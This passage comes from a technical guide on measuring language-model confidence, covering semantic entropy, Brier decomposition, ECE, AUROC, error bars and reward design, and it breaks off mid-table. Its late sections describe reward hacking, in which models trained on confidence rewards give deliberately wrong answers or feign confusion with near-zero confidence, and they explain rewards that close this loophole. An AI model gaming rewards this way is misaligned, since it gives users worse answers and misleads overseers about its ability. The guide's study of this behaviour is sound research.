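Many studies of repeated samples report *semantic entropy* instead of a share. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. It puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other, then computes

−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the groups' shares. The result is 0 if all the replies mean the same thing and 2.30 if ten replies have ten different meanings.

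A scoring rule can't use the entropy of the sampled answers, because entropy isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. It also describes the whole set of replies, not a particular answer. If seven replies are Canberra and three are Sydney, the entropy is 0.61 whether the evaluator scores Canberra or Sydney. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would fix the range but wouldn't make 0.8 mean an 80% chance of being right. Other measures of spread, such as the number of distinct answers, have the same problems.

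To convert entropy into a probability, the evaluator needs held-out questions with known answers. Suppose the model's answers to those questions were right 80% of the time when the entropy was 0, 50% of the time when it was between 0 and 0.7, and 25% of the time when it was higher. An answer to a new question with an entropy of 0.61 then gets a confidence of 0.5, which any proper rule can score. Instead of choosing the bands by hand, the evaluator can use isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never rises as entropy increases.

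All the replies to one question should go in either the fitting set or the test set. Dey and colleagues point out that replies to one prompt often share the same mistakes, so splitting them would leak information about the test set into the fitted map. The map also depends on the number of samples. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.33, but five samples will all give the common answer 59% of the time, making the estimated entropy 0. A map fitted with five samples would therefore be inaccurate for entropies computed from fifty.

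Maps of this type can improve confidences that are already between 0 and 1. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, isotonic regression improved the Brier score of stated confidence in 20 of 21 combinations of model and question set, measured against the model's success rate over 100 attempts. Like temperature scaling, though, a map can't add information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58, so even the best map would have to give most of those answers similar confidences.

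### Ten replies or one stated number

Measuring agreement across ten samples requires generating ten additional complete replies and grouping them, whereas a stated confidence adds a few tokens to the original reply. The difference is largest for models that reason at length, because every sample repeats the reasoning.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. It scores the majority answer and counts the replies that agree with it. The table gives the AUROC.

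| Confidence | Replies | Maths | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average stated number | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement and stated numbers, averaged | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement between two replies scored worse than a single stated confidence. Agreement among eight replies scored better than a single stated confidence but took about eight times as much computation, and averaging the stated confidences from those eight replies scored better still. The most efficient method was to draw two replies and average two signals, their agreement and their stated confidence. This scored better than either signal alone with eight replies. The two signals seem to catch different errors,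 especially in maths.

These results concern only ranking. Del and colleagues avoided the Brier score because neither signal was on a reliable probability scale, so an evaluator would need to use held-out questions to map the combined number to a probability before scoring it. Part of the gain from more replies may also come from scoring a different answer, since the majority answer among eight replies often differs from the answer in a single reply.

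The evidence on calibration is thinner. Ding compared the methods on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini and found an ECE of 0.30 for agreement and 0.32 for the average of ten stated numbers. The second figure covers only the 39 questions with readable numbers, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Small samples also give coarse confidences. When a model chooses between two options five times, the majority's share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *SCOPE* (2026) used this method with two Qwen models judging which of two replies was better, and in five of six tests the AUROC was no better than chance. Sun and colleagues got finer scores from ten calls by asking ten different sub-questions and learning how to weight the replies. This gave up to 282 confidence levels, compared with at most 13 when the model stated a single number, but it sometimes made the ranking worse for models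 that were already strong.

For most evaluations, a single stated confidence is the sensible starting point, and a second reply is the first addition worth making. Larger samples are useful when the evaluator needs the distribution of a model's answers, or when the model doesn't give a usable number.

### Temperature and grouping errors

When confidence is measured as the share of sampled replies that agree, it depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks its most likely token, so nearly every reply is the same and the confidence is close to 1 whatever the question. Higher temperatures make the replies more varied. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model on forecasting questions at different temperatures. Average agreement fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while accuracy stayed at about 37% up to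 1.6 and then fell to 33%. The model would therefore look very overconfident at 0.2 and slightly underconfident at 2.0. *HACK* (2025) likewise found more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

The right sampling temperature depends on the purpose. To estimate how often users will see an answer, the evaluator should sample at the temperature the product uses. To get the best confidence estimates, the evaluator can choose the temperature that gives the best proper score on held-out questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that tuning a single temperature improved both calibration and discrimination compared with fixed settings. Some services don't let developers set the temperature, and Ding couldn't control it in the Claude tests.

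Grouping errors can raise or lower the share of replies counted as agreeing. Suppose eight of ten replies mean Canberra, but the grouping program puts three wordy ones in a separate group. The confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the Brier penalty for a right answer rises from 0.04 to 0.25. Merging different answers makes the model look more certain than it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors separated replies that belonged together, typically wordy refusals.

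*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that programs that group replies by similarity are riskier, because similar replies need not be equivalent. "She was born in 1952" and "She was born in 1953" are nearly identical sentences, but at most one is true. The grouping should also be as strict as the grader. If the grader requires the exact year and the grouping program accepts "the early 1950s" as a match for 1952, the share will include replies the grader would mark wrong.

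## Computing the score and reading it

The average Brier score takes one line of code to compute once every answer has a confidence and an outcome. It is harder to interpret because it depends on both how often the model is right and how good its confidence estimates are.

Suppose two models, C and D, answer the same set of questions. C is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. D is right 60% of the time. It gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.25, and 25% of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.1175, but only D's confidence helps a user find its mistakes, because C's is the same for every answer.

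### Three parts of one average

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains this result. Sort the answers into groups that share the same confidence. If a group's confidence is *q* and the share of right answers in it is *r*, its average penalty is

(*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

This is the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with the actual share of right answers in place of the believed probability. Now average over all the answers, and let *a* be the model's overall accuracy. The average of *r* is *a*, and the average of *r*² exceeds *a*² by the variance of *r*. The whole score is therefore

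average of (*q* − *r*)² − average of (*r* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term is the calibration error. Many papers call it "reliability", although a lower value is better. The second is the *resolution*, which measures discrimination. It is large when some confidence levels have much higher accuracy than others. The third is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the model's accuracy and peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right.

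| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Variance of outcomes | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.1175 |

C wins only because its outcomes vary less.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gets the same terms by scoring three sets of confidences. The first set is the model's own. The second replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its group, and the third replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. The calibration error is the first set's score minus the second's, the resolution is the third's minus the second's, and the variance of the outcomes is the third set's score.

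The method also works for other proper scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) gives the general version. Under the logarithmic score, D gets 0.380 and a constant report of 0.6 would get 0.673, so D's resolution is 0.293.

### Each model faces its own outcomes

The variance of the outcomes doesn't distort comparisons between weather forecasters who predict the same weather. The same is true of language models that forecast the same outside events, because differences between their scores can come only from their forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about the same prediction-market questions. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast would have scored about 0.216.

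C and D, however, forecast whether their own answers are correct, so their outcomes differ even on the same questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore treats outcome variance as comparable only within one model and one dataset.

A skill score adjusts for this. It is the share of the variance that the model's confidence removes:

1 − Brier score / (*a*(1 − *a*))

C's skill is 0 and D's is 0.51. Negative skill means the model would have scored better by stating its overall accuracy every time.

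D has the higher skill score, but which model is better depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who will use every answer gets 10 errors per 100 from C and 40 from D. But someone who needs answers that are at least 93% likely to be right can use half of D's and none of C's. Skill scores are useful for describing a result but risky as a target, because they are improper, as noted earlier, and a model could raise its score by adding wrong answers and giving them very low confidence.

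D's skill may also be less impressive than it looks. If half the questions are easy trivia and half are hard maths, D could get the same figure by assigning 0.95 confidence to every trivia answer and 0.25 to every maths answer. Its confidence would then be constant within each subject, and its skill there would be zero. An evaluator who pools several benchmarks should also calculate the split for each one.

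### What ECE leaves out

Expected calibration error (ECE) is like Murphy's first term, but it averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin instead of the squared gap. It has no resolution term, so C and D both get a perfect score of zero, as does any model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all the confidences with their average never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. In the paper's example, the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports a different number each time, so without bins every forecast is its own group and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero on a large test.

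Hartline and colleagues also designed a calibration measure that honest reports do minimise on average. For each possible cut-off, it splits the forecasts into two groups, adds up confidence minus outcome in each group and squares the two totals. It then averages over all the cut-offs. Always reporting the average chance still does almost as well as honest reporting on a large test, because the measure covers only calibration.

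In practice, ECE can favour the less useful of two confidence signals. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. One was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Every row has the same outcomes, so the Brier scores are comparable.

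| Confidence | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) and the worst Brier score. It stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, which kept its ECE low, but it had half the resolution of sampled agreement.

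### How the bins change the result

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92 right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.88 and gets 78 right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers share one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

On real data, the choice of bins usually makes a smaller difference to the ECE. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of one set of confidences rose from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty, but the ranking of the three methods stayed the same. ECE figures from papers that used different bins are still not comparable.

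Chance also inflates ECE, because accuracy in a small bin rarely equals its expected value. A perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.07. Using more bins increases this inflation, but using too few can hide real calibration errors. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from data without further assumptions.

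Murphy's terms have the same weakness. If every confidence in a test is unique, each group contains one answer, and the formula counts the whole Brier score as calibration error. Binning avoids this, but the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when a bin contains different confidences. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found that with few bins, the sum exceeded the true score by up to 25% on a set of ocean-temperature forecasts.

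The components from Siegert's subtraction method always sum to the Brier score, and the method allows a smooth curve in place of bins. The choice between bins and a curve can change the calibration error, which was 0.022 with bins and 0.010 with a fitted curve on 27 temperature forecasts. The Brier score itself needs no bins, so none of these choices affects it.

### What AUROC adds

Unlike ECE, AUROC distinguishes C from D: it is 0.5 for C and 0.86 for D. But AUROC depends only on ranking. If D's confidences had been 0.60 and 0.59 instead of 0.95 and 0.25, its AUROC would still be 0.86, while its Brier score would have doubled to 0.237.

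AUROC also doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. *System Switch* (2026) compares AUROC only among models of similar accuracy, and does not compare members of one model family whose accuracy ranged from 29% to 60%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) discusses meta-d′, an alternative from psychology that measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same scale as ability at the task itself.

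A single AUROC also covers the whole range of confidence, while a user may care only about the most confident tenth of answers. And it is noisy for accurate models, because every comparison involves one of the model's few mistakes. On 200 questions, C would make only about 20 mistakes.

### Checking a headline about calibration

Studies often find that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported this for ConfidenceBench, their test of stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but they ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first on calibration because of its Brier score, although both models' scores round to 0.103. The published accuracies allow a better comparison.

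| | Accuracy | Brier | Variance of outcomes | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 | 0.344 |

Claude's confidence removed more of the variance, so it carried more information about which answers were right. That could come from better calibration, better resolution or both. Claude's and Gemini's ECEs differ by only 0.017, which is small for 200 questions, and GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE than either, at 0.067. The best evidence for the headline is a smoothed ECE, which avoids bin edges and was 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. The headline may well be right, but the tied Brier scores don't support it.

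The variance of the outcomes also matters when comparing a model with a baseline. Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.191, was one of the five models that did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. But it was right 67% of the time, so its outcomes had a variance of 0.220, compared with 0.1875 for the guesser. Reporting its own accuracy as its confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.220, so the confidence it actually reported was better than that.

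*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* proposes three ways to compare models of unequal accuracy. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. The third has both models rate the same pool of answers. The model with the better ordinary ECE kept its lead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

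The second method, which the paper recommends as the default, penalises honest confidence. Reweighting C's answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.33, because C's reported confidence stays at 0.9. C would get its best reweighted score by reporting 0.6, although 90% of its answers are right. The first method has a similar flaw because it selects questions by their outcomes. Having both models rate a shared pool of answers gives them the same outcomes and keeps the Brier score proper. However, this measures how well the models judge answers they are given, which may differ from how well they judge answers they have just produced.

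### Standard errors

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked. The standard error of the average penalty is the standard deviation of the penalties divided by the square root of the number of questions. C's penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so with 10% wrong, the standard deviation is 0.24. On 400 questions, the standard error is 0.24/20 = 0.012. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average of 0.09, from 0.066 to 0.114.

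D's standard error is 0.011. If the two models had answered separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(0.012² + 0.011²) = 0.016. The interval for the observed difference of 0.0275 would then run from −0.004 to 0.059, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

When both models answer the same questions, it is better to subtract one model's penalty from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those 400 differences. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so some of the noise cancels. If the two models' penalties have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.0115 and the interval narrows to between 0.005 and 0.050, which excludes zero.

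This paired comparison shows that C's Brier score really is lower, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. For that, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference in skill. This difference isn't a simple average, but the evaluator can use the bootstrap to find its interval. A program draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates both skill scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The same procedure works for AUROC. Li and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for their Brier comparisons and found that Claude Opus 4.6 forecast worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, with an interval that excluded zero.

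If a model answers each question several times, the program should draw whole questions, each with all its replies. Suppose C answers each of the 400 questions ten times and never changes its answer or confidence. Treating the 4,000 penalties as independent gives a standard error of 0.004, but the extra replies add no information, so the correct standard error is still 0.012. Groups of related questions should also be drawn whole. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

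Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Free software, including the Python library *evalci* (2026), now handles paired and grouped data.

Comparisons on a large leaderboard also need to account for the number of pairs tested. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so about five pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

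### One number or several

The average Brier score is a good headline figure because it needs no bins, anyone can recompute it from the raw data, and once the answers are fixed, a model can't expect to improve it by misreporting its confidence. The score's separate components lack this protection. For example, a model can get a calibration error of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

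Reporting only the Brier score hides whether a model's problem is poor calibration or poor resolution. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and both have a Brier score of 0.20. One has a calibration error of 0.08 and a resolution of 0.12, so recalibration could lower its score to 0.12. The other has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, so recalibration can't lower its score.

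An average can also hide strong performance on some questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. Perfect forecasts on all the 5% questions would improve the average Brier score only from 0.149 to 0.125. The paper recommends reporting at least a Brier score, a calibration measure and a logarithmic score.

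The best compromise is to put accuracy next to the Brier score in the headline. Readers can then work out the variance of the outcomes and the skill score for themselves, while any ranking of confidence reports for the same answers still uses a proper score. A full report should publish:

- the accuracy, the average Brier score and the version of the formula
- the calibration error, resolution and skill score for each dataset, with the bins or curve used
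- the AUROC
- the number of questions, the replies per question and the standard errors, with paired differences for any claim that one model beats another
- the source of the confidence, the exact prompt, the grader and the treatment of refusals
- a file with the confidence and outcome for every reply, labelled by question, so that others can recalculate everything else

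## When the confidence is scored apart from the answer

A scoring rule needs a confidence and an outcome that concern the same event. They may not if evaluators ask for the confidence before the model answers, or in a separate call. Even when they do, a model trained on the confidence score alone can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

### What each number refers to

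The event that a confidence describes depends on when the evaluator asks for it and what the model can see at that point.

| When the evaluator asks | An honest reply is the probability that |
|---|---|
| Before the model reasons or answers | its next attempt will be right |
| After the answer, in the same reply | this answer is right, given the reasoning |
| In a new call that shows only the question and answer | this answer is right, judged without the reasoning |
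| In a new call that shows only the question | a fresh attempt would be right |

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 60% of its attempts. In two thirds of the attempts the working looks sound, and the answer has an 80% chance of being right. In the other third the working looks shaky, and the chance is 20%. An honest model asked beforehand reports 0.6 every time, for an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. Asked afterwards, it reports 0.8 or 0.2, with an expected penalty of 0.16 either way. The later report scores better because the model has more information by then, so comparing one model's early confidence with another's late confidence is unfair.

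If a separate call asks for a confidence without quoting the original answer, the model may rate a different answer from the one being scored. Suppose it first answered "Sydney" and now reports 0.95 as its confidence in "Canberra". Scored against "Sydney", that report incurs a Brier penalty of 0.90, although the new forecast may be sound. The second prompt should therefore quote the answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the question, the options and "your previous answer", then asks how likely that answer is to be correct.

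Asking about a specific answer also helps when a question has several right ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) suggests that confidence estimated with a second query may depend less on the number of right answers than confidence estimated while answering. For example, a model asked to name a noble gas might give five different gases equally often when sampled repeatedly. Sampled agreement would then give "neon" a confidence of 0.2, but a second call asking whether neon is correct could return 0.99.

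Some evidence suggests that models make a separate judgment after answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal state just before the answer, at the point that determines its first token, had no effect on the confidence it later stated. The information that did affect it appeared after the answer. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, instead of reading off the probabilities that produced the answer.

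### Asking before and asking after

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence, mainly on maths problems. In two of the training set-ups, the target for the confidence was the model's success rate over several attempts at the question. These set-ups differed mainly in whether the model stated its confidence before reasoning or after answering. The table shows results on 1,000 other maths problems.

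| Model | Confidence stated | Accuracy | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | before | 80.1% | 0.151 | 0.681 |
| 7 billion | after | 79.3% | 0.142 | 0.793 |
| 30 billion | before | 82.8% | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| 30 billion | after | 82.7% | 0.114 | 0.787 |

The larger model's early confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was about the same as if it had reported 0.828 every time. This may be partly a training problem. Every attempt at a question has the same target, so if the early confidences barely differ between attempts, the rewards barely differ either, and the model has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues saw early confidence collapse to a few values for this reason in their own method, and fixed it by first training that confidence alone.

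The method asks for an early and a late confidence report. It scores the early one against the success rate and the late one against the outcome of the answer given. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two reports when the answer was right, and fell by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong. The late report therefore reflected some information from the attempt.

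Swapping the two targets should do little harm to the early report, since a single outcome has the same expected value as the success rate, but it should make the late report worse. Suppose a model usually succeeds 60% of the time but sees that this answer has only a 20% chance of being right. If the target is the success rate over ten attempts, including this one, the model should report 0.56 instead of 0.20. In the experiment, swapping made the late confidence's ECE worse in all six tests on unfamiliar questions, and its Brier score worse in five. On the familiar maths problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped targets. The larger model's two versions also followed different training schedules, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

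An early confidence can still be useful because it takes few tokens to produce. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence first, which took about 10 tokens. On maths questions, a model that answered first needed about 840 tokens to reach its confidence, and voting among repeated samples needed about 9,500. A program can use the early confidence to send a hard question to a stronger model before generating an answer. In maths, the early confidence had a lower AUROC, at 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the answer-first model and 0.80 for voting. On programming tasks, it had the highest AUROC of the three.

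### Whose answer it seems to be

Even when the second call quotes the right answer, the confidence can depend on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher each figure was, on average, when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

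| How the model gave its confidence | Confidence | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +0.158 | +0.088 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.195 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.252 |

The event is the same in both cases, so an honest forecaster would give the same number. The size of the effect varied widely. For percentages, it was 0.354 in the larger Qwen3 model and 0.015 in the larger Llama 3.1 model.

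Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Their Brier results probably overstate the benefit. They asked about all four options on every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost any reduction in confidence would improve the score. A model that reported 0.7 for every option would have a Brier score of 0.39, and one that reported 0.5 would have 0.25, though neither model's confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The answers a model chooses are right much more often, so an evaluator should test the change on those before adopting it.

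### Coding agents judging their own work

An evaluator can ask for a confidence estimate before, during or after an agent's work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 difficult programming tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. A separate agent running on the same model made each estimate. Before the work, it saw the task and could read the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed change. In a third version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the change before giving its estimate.

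| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Brier, asked before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier, asked after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier, asked after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier, always reporting the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All nine sets of estimates did worse than a constant forecast of the success rate. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made beforehand than for those made after seeing the finished change, although seeing it should help. The scores were 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewing model's confidence and makes its estimate less sensitive to the difficulty of the task.

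Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT, confidence fell about equally on good and bad changes, so a simple recalibration could have achieved the same improvement. For Gemini and Claude, it fell more on bad changes, which suggests that the search found real faults, but with so few tasks this could be chance. Claude's estimates during the work also fell on successful and failed tasks alike, from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters.

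### A perfect score for a wrong answer

For any fixed answer, a proper rule makes honest confidence the best report, but it can favor choosing a wrong answer. Suppose a model must choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one that is certainly wrong. Reporting 0.6 for the first has an expected Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while reporting 0 for the second has no penalty. The logarithmic and spherical scores have the same problem, since they also give no penalty for reporting 0 on a wrong answer.

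This matters mainly in training, which reinforces whatever earns more reward. Li and colleagues first trained a model to answer correctly and then rewarded only its confidence. The confidence reward rose while the replies became much shorter. When asked to calculate an expression from the given tangent of an angle, the model said the instruction was unclear and reported a confidence of 0.005. Because it always failed, it could easily predict its success rate and earn a high confidence reward.

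Developers can avoid this by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first, then held that answer fixed and trained only the confidence. Li and colleagues trained both at once, but applied the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens and the correctness reward only to the answer tokens. With either method, the answer tokens receive no reward for a deliberately wrong answer.

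### Adding a point for a right answer

Damani and colleagues instead kept a single reward for the whole reply: 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. Wu and colleagues reached the same formula by averaging over abstention thresholds.

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the honest report is still best, and its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This average score rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The answer with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

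The same bonus doesn't work with the logarithmic score. An honest model then expects

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus and Brier | Bonus and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
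| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports a 50% chance of being right loses 0.19 on average. Unless its chance of being right is above about 0.65, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence close to 0.

The arch from the proof of propriety shows how large the bonus has to be. An honest model's expected score is the bonus times *p*, minus the height of the arch at *p*. For this score to keep rising with *p*, the bonus must be at least as large as the arch's steepest slope, which is at *p* = 0. That slope is 1 for both the Brier and the spherical score, so a bonus of 1 is just enough for either. The logarithmic arch has a slope of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough. Damani and colleagues therefore limit their general result to bounded rules.

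A bonus of 1 is only just large enough for the Brier score, so doubling the Brier penalty without changing the bonus reopens the loophole. The expected reward becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative for any chance below one half. A developer could accidentally double the penalty by asking for confidence both before and after the answer and scoring both against the same outcome. Scoring the earlier confidence against the success rate, as Finlay and colleagues did, avoids most of the extra penalty, because an accurate forecast of that rate incurs almost no penalty.

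A leaderboard that ranks entrants by Brier score alone has the same loophole, and can close it by ranking them on accuracy minus the Brier score. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would get 0.724 and Claude Opus 4.6 would get 0.657, although their Brier scores were tied. Most of that difference comes from accuracy, so the combined figure suits a contest for the best answers with honest confidence, but is a poor measure of confidence alone.

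### The general condition

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe when the bonus can vary with the confidence. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, honest confidence and the best available answer are both optimal exactly when

*f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) = *g*′(*q*)/*q* ≤ 0 for every *q* between 0 and 1, and *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0)

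Here *f*(0) and *g*(0) are the values the rewards approach as the confidence falls to 0. The first part makes the reward proper and ensures that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The second part means that, when confidence is close to 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the two ratios are strictly negative throughout, stating any confidence other than the true chance of being right lowers the expected reward, and a higher chance of being right always raises it.

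The condition only has to hold at zero confidence. An honest model's expected reward is *pf*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*p*), and when the reward is proper, the slope of this expression is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises, the slope is smallest at 0, so if it is nonnegative there, it is nonnegative for every *p*.

The Brier score with the bonus passes because both ratios equal −2 and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. Without the bonus it fails, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is unlimited. A reward can still pass if its penalty for confident *wrong* answers is unlimited. One example is the reward that Tan and colleagues obtained by averaging over abstention thresholds, which is *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong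 one.

A model can exploit a flawed reward by giving wrong answers only some of the time. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it can lower this to 30% by replacing half its answers with gibberish. It gains from doing so whenever the expected reward for reporting its confidence honestly is higher at 30% than at 60%.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a small open model, on four datasets. HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two of HotpotQA's passages at random, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. The table gives the share of correct answers after training for some of the difficulty levels.

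| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
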